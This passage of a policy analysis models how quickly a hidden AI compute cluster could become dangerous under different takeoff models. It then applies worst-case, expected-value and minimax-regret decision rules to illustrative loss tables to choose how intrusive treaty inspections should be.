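The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other laboratories. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

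Earlier figures relied heavily on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported gains of around four times at Anthropic and around two times in METR's own survey work, and noted that both reports came with strong cautions. The caution is justified because, in a randomised trial of early-2025 tools that Sarma and colleagues discuss, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

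Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the self-reported fourfold gain in labour productivity was really about 1.6-fold. Overall progress would speed up by less, since it needs computing power as well as labour.

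METR's November figures changed some forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect that by the end of 2027 there will be AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

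The three models differ on the "if" in Cotra's sentence. A doubled pace fits all of them. The gradual model predicts that AI will speed up research modestly before it does so dramatically. Under the compute-limited model, a company with enormous computing power can accelerate, and in the software-driven model, a doubling is an early stage of the loop. A better test would be to hold a laboratory's chips constant and see whether the pace kept rising. For a treaty, someone would have to run that test on a few thousand chips, because a result from Anthropic's data centres might not carry over to a small hidden data centre.

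### Why nobody has settled the question

Sarma and colleagues finished their review before METR's November report, but most of their complaints about the evidence still apply. A single team or individual usually builds each influential model, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. Some inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The most useful data on automation, such as internal productivity figures, belong to companies with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

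Forecasters have no track record to point to either, because the event they are predicting has not happened. An analysis of 95 older predictions about AI found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', or from predictions that had already failed. In late 2025, Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved an estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. The group's latest forecast for automated research, a related milestone, is again 2027. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a treaty's detection requirement may have to last for decades.

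Some of the disagreement is about words, and the models may be more alike than they seem. In Davidson's model of takeoff, AI automates research bit by bit, and the world has often changed greatly by the time AI fully matches people. This fits the gradual view of takeoff even if the last stretch is fast. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They recommend that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than point estimates to optimise around.

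### From a model to a deadline

Inspectors can use a scenario only if it tells them how long they have. A simple formula does this for any takeoff model that can supply three quantities:

- N is the number of chips that could produce the dangerous capability with the algorithms known when the treaty is signed.
- n is the number of chips in the hidden cluster.
- g is the factor by which better algorithms stretch computing power each year. With g = 3, a task that needs 3,000 chips today needs 1,000 a year from now.

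After t years, the capability needs only N/gᵗ chips. The covert project becomes dangerous when that number falls to n, which happens when gᵗ = N/n. Let k be log₁₀(N/n), the number of factors of ten between the hidden cluster and the one it would need. The time to danger is then

T = k ln 10 / ln g.

Now suppose the parties want a 90 percent chance of finding the project before T, and let q be the annual detection chance. If each year's search is independent, the project escapes for T years with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. Setting this equal to 0.1 and substituting for T gives

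q = 1 − g^(−1/k).

The worked example sets N at 1 million H100-equivalents, so hidden clusters of 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 have k = 1, 2 and 3. Each takeoff model has its own value of g. All these values are illustrative. Each cell shows the time to danger, then the annual detection chance that inspectors would need.

| Takeoff model | 100,000 chips (k = 1) | 10,000 chips (k = 2) | 1,000 chips (k = 3) |
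|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, g = 1.5 | 5.7 years, 33% | 11.4 years, 18% | 17.0 years, 13% |
| Compute-limited, g = 3 | 2.1 years, 67% | 4.2 years, 42% | 6.3 years, 31% |
| Software-driven, g = 10 | 1 year, 90% | 2 years, 68% | 3 years, 54% |

A smaller cluster is harder to detect, but it also takes longer to become dangerous, so inspectors have more years to find it and can accept a lower chance of detection in each year.

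For projects exactly at the threshold, the three requirements give annual detection chances of 70, 60 and 50 percent. These are high enough in the gradual and compute-limited rows, though the loose requirement only just exceeds the 67 percent it needs. All three are too low in the software-driven row.

The weaker requirements are harder to meet for projects below the threshold. Images and electricity records have only a 5 percent annual chance of detecting a cluster of 1,000 chips. Adding chip records raises that to about 29 percent, and adding people as a source raises it to 50 percent. The 1,000-chip column lists the required chance as 13 percent in the gradual model, 31 percent in the compute-limited model and 54 percent in the software-driven model. Images and electricity records are therefore too weak even in the gradual model, in which inspectors have 17 years. Adding chip records is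 enough in the gradual model and nearly enough in the compute-limited one. Even with people added, detection falls slightly short of the requirement in the software-driven model.

#### How far to trust the inputs

N and n affect the deadline only through their ratio, N/n. The deadline is the same for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips when the capability needs 1 million as for a cluster of 100,000 when it needs 10 million. A tenfold mistake about N therefore changes the deadline as much as a tenfold mistake about n, the size of the hidden cluster. If the capability needs 100,000 chips rather than 1 million, the deadline for a 10,000-chip cluster at g = 3 falls from 4.2 years to 2.1. Better instruments can improve inspectors' estimate of n, but not of N.

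The evidence on g is also poor. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. For a 10,000-chip cluster, a g of 2 puts the deadline at 6.6 years and requires a 29 percent chance of detection each year, while a g of 50 shortens the deadline to 1.2 years and raises the required chance to 86 percent. Other studies of language models have central estimates between about 2 and 20, but most of them rely on few data points and leave out much of the progress that comes from training a model further after its initial run.

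The software-driven row uses the author's best guess for progress that is already under way, so it is hardly an extreme case. The other two rows use lower values because a small, isolated project might benefit less from new algorithms, and because a treaty might slow their discovery. Robust decision-making, covered later, can test many more than three values.

Plan A offers a rough check. If the dangerous capability would take all the world's computing power, a project with 1.5 percent of that power is short by a factor of about 67, which makes k about 1.8. The project would need more than ten years only if g is below about 1.5. At g = 3 it would need just under four years, and at g = 10 less than two. The estimate of more than ten years is therefore plausible for a treaty that restrains algorithms, but drafters should not use it for one that limits only computation.

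#### What the formula leaves out

The formula keeps g constant, but g would rise in a software-driven takeoff. If progress were tenfold in the first year and a further hundredfold in the second, a 1,000-chip project would be dangerous after two years instead of three. The required annual chance of detection would rise from 54 to 68 percent.

Hardware growth would shorten the deadline too. If a covert project could expand its computing power by half each year, through smuggling or better chips, its effective g would rise from 3 to 4.5. A cluster that started with 1,000 chips would then become dangerous in 4.6 years instead of 6.3.

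Theft could do more damage, because a project that steals an advanced model does not have to train one. If the stolen model cut the computing power still needed by nine-tenths, k would immediately fall by 1, and at g = 3 the project would gain about two years. Copying a model's behaviour can also save a lot of compute. In an example from Epoch AI's article, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the original training compute.

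The need for large experiments may give inspectors more time. If researchers can test important ideas only on a very large cluster, a small project cannot make its own discoveries at the rate g implies, and will depend on what others publish or fail to protect. A treaty that keeps algorithms secret would then extend the deadline, though it would also make research less open.

The deadline also has to allow time for a response. If the other parties need a year to act on a discovery, then at g = 10 inspectors have two years instead of three to find a 1,000-chip project, and no time to find a 100,000-chip project.

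Finally, T is the time until a project has a dangerous capability, which may not give it a decisive advantage. Rivals might be able to defend themselves with their own lawful AI, especially if the treaty lets them keep improving it. In the gradual model, a 1,000-chip project might take 17 years to reach the capability, and everyone else might have overtaken it long before then.

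## Building the loss table and applying the two standard rules

Once inspectors know how soon they must find a covert project, governments have to decide how much intrusion to accept. To do this, they need to measure the burden of inspections and the harm from missed projects on one scale and add them to get a single loss. The burden is the money spent, the secrets exposed and the chance that a demanding requirement prevents any agreement.

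### The burden of inspections

Money is probably the smallest part. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo about Plan A, say the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) leaves inspection budgets out of its model because they are usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. Enforcement does become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors can then breach the treaty (Koopmanschap and Barten).

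Secrets matter more, including an AI company's model weights (the numbers that training produces), algorithms and user data. Baker and colleagues note that states have historically cared most about leaks that threaten their security. Daley adds that a government must consider what a rival could infer years later by running better AI on the records the rival's inspectors kept.

Leaks can also help the projects a treaty is meant to stop. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, estimates that covert projects could use about 38 percent of all AI progress if laboratories had to publish their training code and algorithms. The share would be 24 percent if only selected auditors saw these and passed on safety findings, and 7 percent under near-total secrecy. These are rough guesses about publishing research, which reveals far more than most inspections would.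 But a leak of code or algorithms still gives inspectors less time to find a covert project, so drafters should count it as a harm as well as a burden.

The largest part of the burden may be the risk of ending up with no treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating, but the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no deal with inspections is possible.

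They give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed the any-time, any-place inspections that it later refused to accept itself, and the talks failed. In the second round, which led to the treaty, it asked for access to a single missile factory and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also changed by then, so the narrower inspections may not fully explain the agreement.

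In the worked example, having no treaty counts as a loss of 100 points, and the loose, middle and strict requirements have a 1, 6 and 30 percent chance of preventing an agreement. These figures and all the losses below are illustrative.

| Requirement | Money | Exposed secrets | Risk of no agreement | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 30 | 40 |

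### Adding the harm

A violator who knows the threshold has little reason to build far below it, so each cell uses the harm from the largest project likely to escape detection. The detection chances and deadlines from the earlier sections give a rough guide to how often a project exactly at the threshold would stay hidden until it became dangerous. In the software-driven model, the chance is 30 percent under the loose requirement, 16 percent under the middle one and 12.5 percent under the strict one. In the compute-limited model, the chances are about 8, 2 and 1 percent, and in the gradual model they are at most about 0.1 percent.

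The harms in the table follow the same order as these chances but are not proportional to them. A bigger cluster can run more copies of a dangerous AI, and a project could do some damage, such as breaking into computer networks, long before it came close to winning a decisive advantage. Each cell shows cost plus harm.

| Requirement | Gradual model | Compute-limited model | Software-driven model |
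|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 2 + 100 = 102 |
| Middle | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 70 = 80 |
| Strict | 40 + 0 = 40 | 40 + 2 = 42 | 40 + 30 = 70 |

Before applying any rule, drafters can discard dominated options. One requirement dominates another if its loss is no larger in any column and smaller in at least one. Drafters can make this comparison without knowing which takeoff model is true. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that researchers essentially all agree on removing dominated options.

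Suppose someone proposes keeping the middle threshold of 10,000 chips but letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The inspectors would find a little more, which would cut the harms to 1, 7 and 62, but the cost would rise from 10 to 30. The losses would be 31, 37 and 92, higher than the middle requirement's in every column, so drafters could drop the proposal.

None of the three original requirements dominates another. The loose one has the smallest loss in the gradual model, the middle one in the compute-limited model and the strict one in the software-driven model. The middle requirement fails to dominate the strict one only because its loss in the software-driven model is 10 points higher. If the strict requirement's loss there were 50 instead of 40, the middle one would dominate it.

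### The worst-case rule

The mathematician Abraham Wald studied a rule for choosing among the remaining options without any probabilities. If L(a, s) is the loss of requirement a in state s, the worst-case rule selects the requirement with the smallest value of

max over s of L(a, s).

The largest losses are 102 for the loose requirement, 80 for the middle one and 70 for the strict one, so the rule selects the strict requirement. All three numbers come from the software-driven column.

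The strongest argument for the rule is that some harm is irreversible. An insurer that underestimates house fires can raise its premiums the following year, but a state whose rival has gained a decisive advantage may never get to revise the treaty. The case for using averages is strongest when gains in good years can offset losses in bad ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related argument about global warming in *Laws of Fear*, where he finds the rule appealing for potentially catastrophic risks to which science cannot assign probabilities. His later article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a possible source of such risks.

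Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, is much more critical of the rule as a general guide, calling it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows four exceptions, including when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. That exception gives the rule little support, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same precautions.

His complaint is easy to reproduce in the table. If the strict requirement itself added 49 points of loss instead of 40, its total losses would be 49, 51 and 79. It would still win under the worst-case rule, because 79 is less than 80. To save that one point in the software-driven model, the parties would accept 38 extra points of loss in the gradual model and 33 in the compute-limited one. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that anyone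 who followed the rule consistently would make absurd decisions, such as refusing a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way there. The statistician Leonard Savage also objected to the rule's pessimism and proposed comparing regrets instead, which is the subject of the next section.

The answer also depends on which states the drafters list. Suppose they add a fourth model in which software improves so fast that even a handful of chips is enough, and every requirement fails equally, with a harm of 100. The losses in that model would be 102, 110 and 140, so the worst-case rule would select the loose requirement. Adding a more dangerous model would therefore lead to weaker inspections, because stricter requirements don't reduce the harm in the new worst case.

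This is difficult because nobody has a complete list. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the possible outcomes of frontier AI cannot be fully enumerated, and recommends systematically inventing plausible catastrophes before assigning losses to them. Dominitz and Manski want a realistic list, meaning one that doesn't ignore credible information or assume knowledge nobody has, but they admit that this leaves the meaning of "realistic" vague.

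A loss that is the same under every requirement can also change which one the worst-case rule selects. Limiting AI means forgoing some of its benefits. Suppose these are worth 70 points in the gradual model, where AI would have done little harm anyway, and nothing in the other two. Adding 70 to the gradual column raises the strict requirement's largest loss to 110 and the middle requirement's to 81, while the loose requirement's stays at 102. The worst-case rule now selects the middle requirement, even though the forgone benefits should not affect the choice, because the treaty limits AI equally under all three.

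### The expected-value rule

The expected-value rule uses every column. It gives each state a probability p(s) and selects the requirement with the smallest average loss,

Σ p(s) L(a, s).

Three invented sets of weights lead to three different choices.

| Weights on gradual, compute-limited and software-driven | Loose | Middle | Strict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 9.9 | 12.9 | 40.8 | Loose |
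| 50%, 30%, 20% | 35.5 | 26.9 | 46.6 | Middle |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 86.3 | 66.9 | 64.2 | Strict |

To find where the choice changes, suppose that the compute-limited model has no weight and the software-driven model has probability p. The average losses are then

- loose: 5 + 97p
- middle: 11 + 69p
- strict: 40 + 30p

The loose requirement is best when p is below 6/28 (about 21 percent), the strict one when p is above 29/39 (about 74 percent), and the middle one in between.

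The middle requirement beats the loose one whenever the compute-limited model has more than a 20 percent chance of being right, even if the software-driven model has none. The strict requirement cannot be the best choice unless the software-driven model has at least about a 71 percent chance, however the remaining probability is divided.

#### Why use probabilities nobody trusts

Bayesian decision theorists treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold without any record of past takeoffs. They argue that officials can't avoid using one here. With these losses, a government that chooses the strict requirement is acting as if the software-driven model were at least 71 percent likely, even if no one has stated a probability, and stating one lets other people dispute it.

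The probabilities can also be rough. If one adviser puts 30 percent on the software-driven model, another puts 70 percent on it, and both put the rest on the gradual model, they disagree widely about the future of AI but should both choose the middle requirement. Forecasters already offer such probabilities. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

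Bayesians can also update their weights when they get new evidence. Suppose a delegation starts with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and then a laboratory holds its chips constant and finds that its research keeps accelerating. If that result is four times as likely under the software-driven model as under either of the others, the weight on the software-driven model rises from 20 to 50 percent. The average losses become 60 for the loose requirement, 47 for the middle one and 55 for the strict one. The delegation should be more worried, but it should keep the middle requirement because that still has the lowest average loss.

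This defence works best for a single decision-maker. A treaty has at least two, and they share no prior (a set of probabilities to start from). Dominitz and Manski, writing about missing data in surveys, complain that researchers must often choose a prior when there is "little credible basis" for one. They call competing confident beliefs "dueling certitudes" when none has good evidence behind it. Forecasts of AI takeoff are rarely that confident, but a delegation that has to defend a position in negotiations may well make them sound so.

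Averaging the delegations' probabilities would give them a reason to exaggerate, and nobody could prove that they were doing it. Suppose one delegation assigns weights of 90, 8 and 2 percent, which favour the loose requirement, and the other assigns 60, 10 and 30. The averages are 75, 9 and 16, and the middle requirement has the lowest expected loss, at 22.7 against 23.9 for the next lowest. If the first delegation pretends to be certain of the gradual model, the averages become 80, 5 and 15, and the loose requirement wins with 21.4 against 21.7.

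Evidence might eventually lead the parties to similar probabilities, but they have to settle the requirement before then. Each government can still use the expected-value rule privately, and everyone can use the crossover points to see which disagreements about takeoff would change the choice.

### Testing the losses

Both rules depend on estimates of losses, and different governments will estimate them differently. Financial costs are easy to estimate. The harm from exposed secrets is harder, though experiments can help. Daley proposes that technical experts test in advance how much each monitoring device leaks when a rival queries it repeatedly and combines the answers with other data. Such a test would show what a rival could learn, but only the inspected government knows how much that would hurt. Iraq's case suggests that outsiders can misjudge this harm badly.

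The hardest comparison is between these burdens and a rival's decisive advantage. Officials can check their scores by restating them as a gamble. Under the expected-value rule, a certain loss of 40 is as bad as a 40 percent chance of losing 100. A government that scores the strict requirement's burdens at 40 should be willing to bear them to remove a 40 percent chance of a 100-point catastrophe, but not to remove a 30 percent chance. If its officials would gladly accept strict inspections to remove a 10 percent chance, either the 40 is too high or the catastrophe should score more than 100.

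Drafters can also multiply all the harms by the same factor to see when the choice changes. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the middle requirement remains best under the expected-value rule if the true harms are between about 0.5 and 2.9 times those in the table. The worst-case rule is less stable here, because its choice switches from strict to middle if the true harms are less than three-quarters of those in the table.

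Better inspections could also change the result. With the same weights, the strict requirement would beat the middle one under the expected-value rule if the loss it imposes fell from 40 to about 20. Most of that loss comes from the 30 percent risk of no agreement, so reducing it that far would require inspections that governments find easier to accept, like the missile sensor in the INF talks.

The loss from having no treaty may be the least certain number of all. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years, and puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 percent. It rates a covert project's success as only about 1.3 times as bad as a collapse, and so considers collapse the bigger danger overall. The comparison is loose because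 these estimates concern a treaty that already exists, but they suggest that drafters should take the loss of a treaty about as seriously as a missed project.

That loss also depends on the takeoff model, although the worked example sets it at 100 throughout. Going without a treaty might do little harm if progress is gradual and enormous harm if it is software-driven. Suppose the loss is 200 in the software-driven model, and that the harms from insp

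ection expenses, exposed secrets and missed projects count only if the treaty exists. The losses in the software-driven column become 102 for the loose requirement, 82 for the middle one and 88 for the strict one. As long as the software-driven model remains the worst case, the worst-case rule now selects the middle requirement, because insisting on strict inspections too often leaves the parties without a treaty.

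## Choosing by minimax regret

The worst-case rule selected the strict requirement because of a single column, in which every requirement does badly. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, instead measures each option against the best one available in the same state, an idea he first put forward in a 1951 review of Wald's work. The regret of requirement a under takeoff model s is

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s),

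where b runs through every requirement on the list. Minimax regret selects the requirement with the smallest value of

max over s of R(a, s).

Savage disliked the word "regret" because it seemed to him "charged with emotion". The word also suggests that people will eventually find out what they missed, which the parties to a treaty may never do.

Drafters who have a loss table can make the minimax regret choice by hand. They subtract the smallest loss in each column from every loss in that column to get the regrets, then choose the row whose largest regret is smallest. In the worked example, the smallest losses are 5 in the gradual model, 18 in the compute-limited model and 70 in the software-driven model. Both the losses and the regrets are illustrative.

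| Requirement | Gradual model | Compute-limited model | Software-driven model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Middle | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict | 35 | 24 | 0 | 35 |

The middle requirement has the lowest figure in the last column, so the rule selects it.

The strict requirement has its maximum regret, 35, in the gradual model. Loose inspections would have been almost enough there, so the parties would have accepted more intrusion and risked losing the treaty for little benefit. The loose requirement has its maximum regret, 32, in the software-driven model, where it misses projects that stricter inspections would have found. Minimax regret measures both mistakes on the same scale.

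Minimax regret still selects the middle requirement if the true harms are between about 0.5 and 1.6 times those in the loss table, and selects the strict one if they are higher. The expected-value rule with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent selected the middle requirement up to 2.9 times, so a smaller underestimate of the danger is enough to change the choice under minimax regret.

### Losses that no requirement can prevent

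Planners of power stations and other infrastructure often prefer regret to the worst-case rule, partly because the worst-case rule is sensitive to losses that no choice can change, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022). For example, if Britain switched to heating homes with hydrogen, the cost of hydrogen infrastructure could determine how many power stations planners would build under the worst-case rule. Subtracting the smallest loss in each column removes such costs.

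The same subtraction keeps the choice stable in the treaty example. Adding 70 points of forgone benefits to every entry in the gradual column changed the worst-case rule's choice from the strict requirement to the middle one, but it leaves every regret unchanged. Adding a fourth model, in which every requirement fails equally, changed the worst-case rule's choice to the loose requirement. The regrets in that model are 0 for the loose requirement, 8 for the middle and 38 for the strict, and the middle requirement still has the smallest maximum regret, at 10.

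Anderson and Zachary also compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Picking an option at random would give an average of 0.5, so both rules help and the difference between them is small.

Savage objected instead that the worst-case rule can make evidence worthless. Suppose someone suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit, while using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury that counts as a loss of 10 if it isn't. Someone who follows the worst-case rule replaces the ladder no matter how many tests suggest it is safe.

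Treaty parties could face the same problem. Suppose they can run a free test of whether the software-driven model is true, and the test is right 90 percent of the time. They plan to adopt the strict requirement after a positive result and the middle one after a negative result. In the software-driven model, this plan has an average loss of 71, compared with 70 from always being strict, so parties following the worst-case rule would reject it. The plan's largest regret is 8.9, in the gradual model, compared with 10 for the middle requirement, so parties following minimax regret would use the test.

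### What a low regret guarantees

The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for two decades. As he and Dominitz restate his argument, an option's largest regret measures how far it can be from the best choice, whichever state is true. If one of the three takeoff models is right, the middle requirement will leave the parties at most 10 points worse off than if they had known which one. A delegation that is sure of the gradual model and one that is sure of the software-driven model can both check this without agreeing on how likely each model is. Dominitz and Manski consider minimax regret a reasonable rule, but they think no rule is best in general.

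The guarantee is only relative, however. The middle requirement loses 80 points in the software-driven model, and its regret there is 10 only because the strict requirement loses 70. If every loss in that column were 1,000 points higher, the regrets would be the same. A government that could not survive a loss above 75 would have good reason to prefer the strict requirement, however much it wastes in the gradual model. Drafters who use minimax regret should therefore show negotiators the loss table as well.

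Savage himself thought the rule could not be defended categorically. He imagined an even-money bet on whether petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Because the rule ignores probabilities, following it would mean tossing a coin to choose a side, although betting against obsolescence was clearly sound. He found the rule acceptable when the largest regret of the option it selects is small compared with what other serious options risk in states that are at least somewhat credible. The middle requirement passes that test fairly well, since its largest regret is 10, compared with 32 and 35 for the others.

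### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose one delegation proposes dismantling the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Suppose also that this adds 20 points of loss in every model, and that forgoing the benefits of AI adds another 70 in the gradual model and 40 in the compute-limited one. The total losses are then 90, 60 and 20, and the regrets change as follows.

| Option | Gradual model | Compute-limited model | Software-driven model | Largest regret |
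|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0 | 24 | 82 | 82 |
| Middle | 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Strict | 35 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| Dismantle the supply chain | 85 | 42 | 0 | 85 |

The smallest loss in the software-driven model has fallen from 70 to 20, which raises the regret of each of the three original requirements there by 50. The rule now selects the strict requirement, even though nobody has learned anything new about takeoff or inspections. The rule would never select dismantling, because it has the largest regret.

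The middle requirement would still beat each of the other three options in a two-way comparison. Anderson and Zachary show that such comparisons can form a cycle. For example, if three options have losses of (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) across three states, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Whoever sets the order of votes could then decide the outcome.

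The switch to the strict requirement is hard to defend on any view of takeoff, because once dismantling is an option, no set of probabilities makes the strict requirement best under the expected-value rule. The parties could even do better in every model by drawing lots, which Savage allows. A three-in-four chance of the middle requirement and a one-in-four chance of dismantling would give average losses of about 31, 29 and 65, compared with 40, 42 and 70 for the strict requirement.

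A delegation could exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best one in at least one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make the original option win. All three requirements meet this condition. A delegation that wanted the strict requirement would need to add a proposal that had a loss below 45 in the software-driven model but performed very badly in the other models. Supporters of the loose requirement would find this harder, because their proposal would need to bring a net gain of more than 21 points in the gradual model.

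Counting the risk that a proposal would end the talks removes much of the danger. The 20-point loss assigned to dismantling includes almost nothing for that risk. If the risk were 50 percent, the loss would be at least 50 points in every model, and the middle requirement would again have the smallest maximum regret. The rule needs a list of options that governments might accept, and somebody other than the delegations should probably draw it up.

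As another remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option's loss with the median loss in its column instead of the smallest, which gives one extreme proposal much less influence. In the worked example, this version selects the middle requirement whether or not dismantling is on the list. However, a delegation could shift the median by proposing several near-copies of one requirement.

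### What a consistent rule would have to give up

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected early on that adding an option can change the rule's choice even if the new option isn't chosen. Savage illustrates this with a customer who asks a butcher for chicken, hears that the shop also has geese, and switches to duck. He replies that the rule is a rule of thumb for situations in which people's probabilities are too vague to define "best", and that nobody claims it finds the best option.

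Mathematicians have tried to settle the matter by listing conditions that a sensible rule should meet and finding which rules meet them. Milnor (1951) compared several rules this way in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum that he published as a paper in 1954. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz had already done so for his own rule, with axioms borrowed from Chernoff. Three conditions matter most for the treaty.

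| Condition | Worst-case rule | Average with equal weights | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option that nobody chooses never changes the choice | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Adding the same loss to every option in one state never changes the choice | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |
| Splitting one state into identical copies never changes the choice | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |

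The last condition matters because experts can publish many versions of one idea. With equal weights on the three takeoff models, the middle requirement has the lowest average loss. If six research groups each contribute a version of the software-driven model, and drafters count each version as a separate state, the strict requirement has the lowest average loss. Minimax regret gives the same answer whether drafters count that model once or six times.

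A rule that treats all the models alike probably can't avoid this trade-off. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under some technical conditions, a rule that ranks options by their regrets and ignores unchosen options must be the expected-value rule with some set of probabilities. If the rule also treats every model alike, the probabilities must be equal, so adding copies of a model changes the answer. People willing to state unequal probabilities can meet all three conditions by dividing a model's probability among its copies.

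Researchers later looked for a weaker version of the first condition that minimax regret does meet. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) gives axioms that together imply the rule. Anderson and Zachary count eight and describe the two that concern new options. One applies when there is no uncertainty, so that each option has the same outcome in every state. It requires that adding an option that isn't chosen must not change the choice among the others. The other axiom requires the same whenever, in each state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

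Under the second of these axioms, many proposals can be added to the list without changing the choice. The earlier proposal for inspections anywhere at any time had losses of 31, 37 and 92, and in every model some existing requirement did better, so adding it could not affect the result. Adding the proposal to dismantle the supply chain could, because its loss in the software-driven model was smaller than that of any earlier option. Stoye treats this sensitivity to the list as a sign that the decision-maker sees real ambiguity about the state of the world. That makes it less of a mistake, but it doesn't help a negotiator whose opponent controls the list.

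Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out the worst-case rule only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, the axioms also allow rules that ignore those states. In the worked example, losses in the software-driven model run from 70 to 102, and no loss elsewhere exceeds 42. Someone who accepted all of Milnor's axioms could therefore still reject the worst-case rule for this table. Puppe and Schlag report that minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way.

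### Delegations with different beliefs

Savage thought that switching to a different choice because of an added option that isn't itself chosen seemed less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is also available. He proposed a version of the rule for groups such as juries, whose members share the same goal but hold different beliefs. Each member uses their own probabilities to calculate the expected loss of every option. Their regret for an option is its expected loss minus that of their favourite. The group then adopts the option whose largest regret across all members is smallest.

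One delegation might put weights of 90, 8 and 2 percent on the gradual, compute-limited and software-driven models, while another puts 10, 10 and 80. The first prefers the loose requirement and would regret the middle one by 3.0 points and the strict one by 31. The second prefers the strict requirement and would regret the middle one by 2.7 points and the loose one by 22. The middle requirement is therefore a good compromise, even though the two governments disagree almost completely about which model is right.

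Savage saw several flaws in his proposal. It is undemocratic, because an opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do, although that may suit a treaty between two states. Members can also lie about their beliefs. If the second delegation's weights were instead 60, 10 and 30 percent, honest reports would lead to the middle requirement. The first delegation could change the result to the loose requirement by pretending to be certain of the gradual model, the same bluff that worked when the parties averaged their probabilities.

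The most worrying flaw is that a compromise that looked fair at the signing may not last. Savage warns that once evidence arrives, one member will probably want to break the agreement, and a government can usually withdraw from a treaty. He also assumes that all members value outcomes in the same way, which rival governments plainly don't.

### The models that decide the answer

In the original table, minimax regret still selects the middle requirement if drafters remove any one of the three takeoff models, but adding a model can change the choice. Suppose experts propose a faster model, in which software progress is explosive but only for projects with at least several thousand chips. Strict inspections work well in this model because any cluster small enough to escape them is too small to take off. The losses are 102 for the loose requirement, 108 for the middle one and 65 for the strict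 one.

The largest regrets become 37 for the loose requirement, 43 for the middle one and 35 for the strict one. The strict requirement is now the best choice, and the middle one falls from first place to last. Only two points separate the strict requirement from the loose one, so by Savage's own standard there is no longer much reason to use the rule. The expected-value rule is steadier. If the older models keep their relative weights of 50, 30 and 20, it favors the middle requirement until the faster model's probability reaches about 31 percent.

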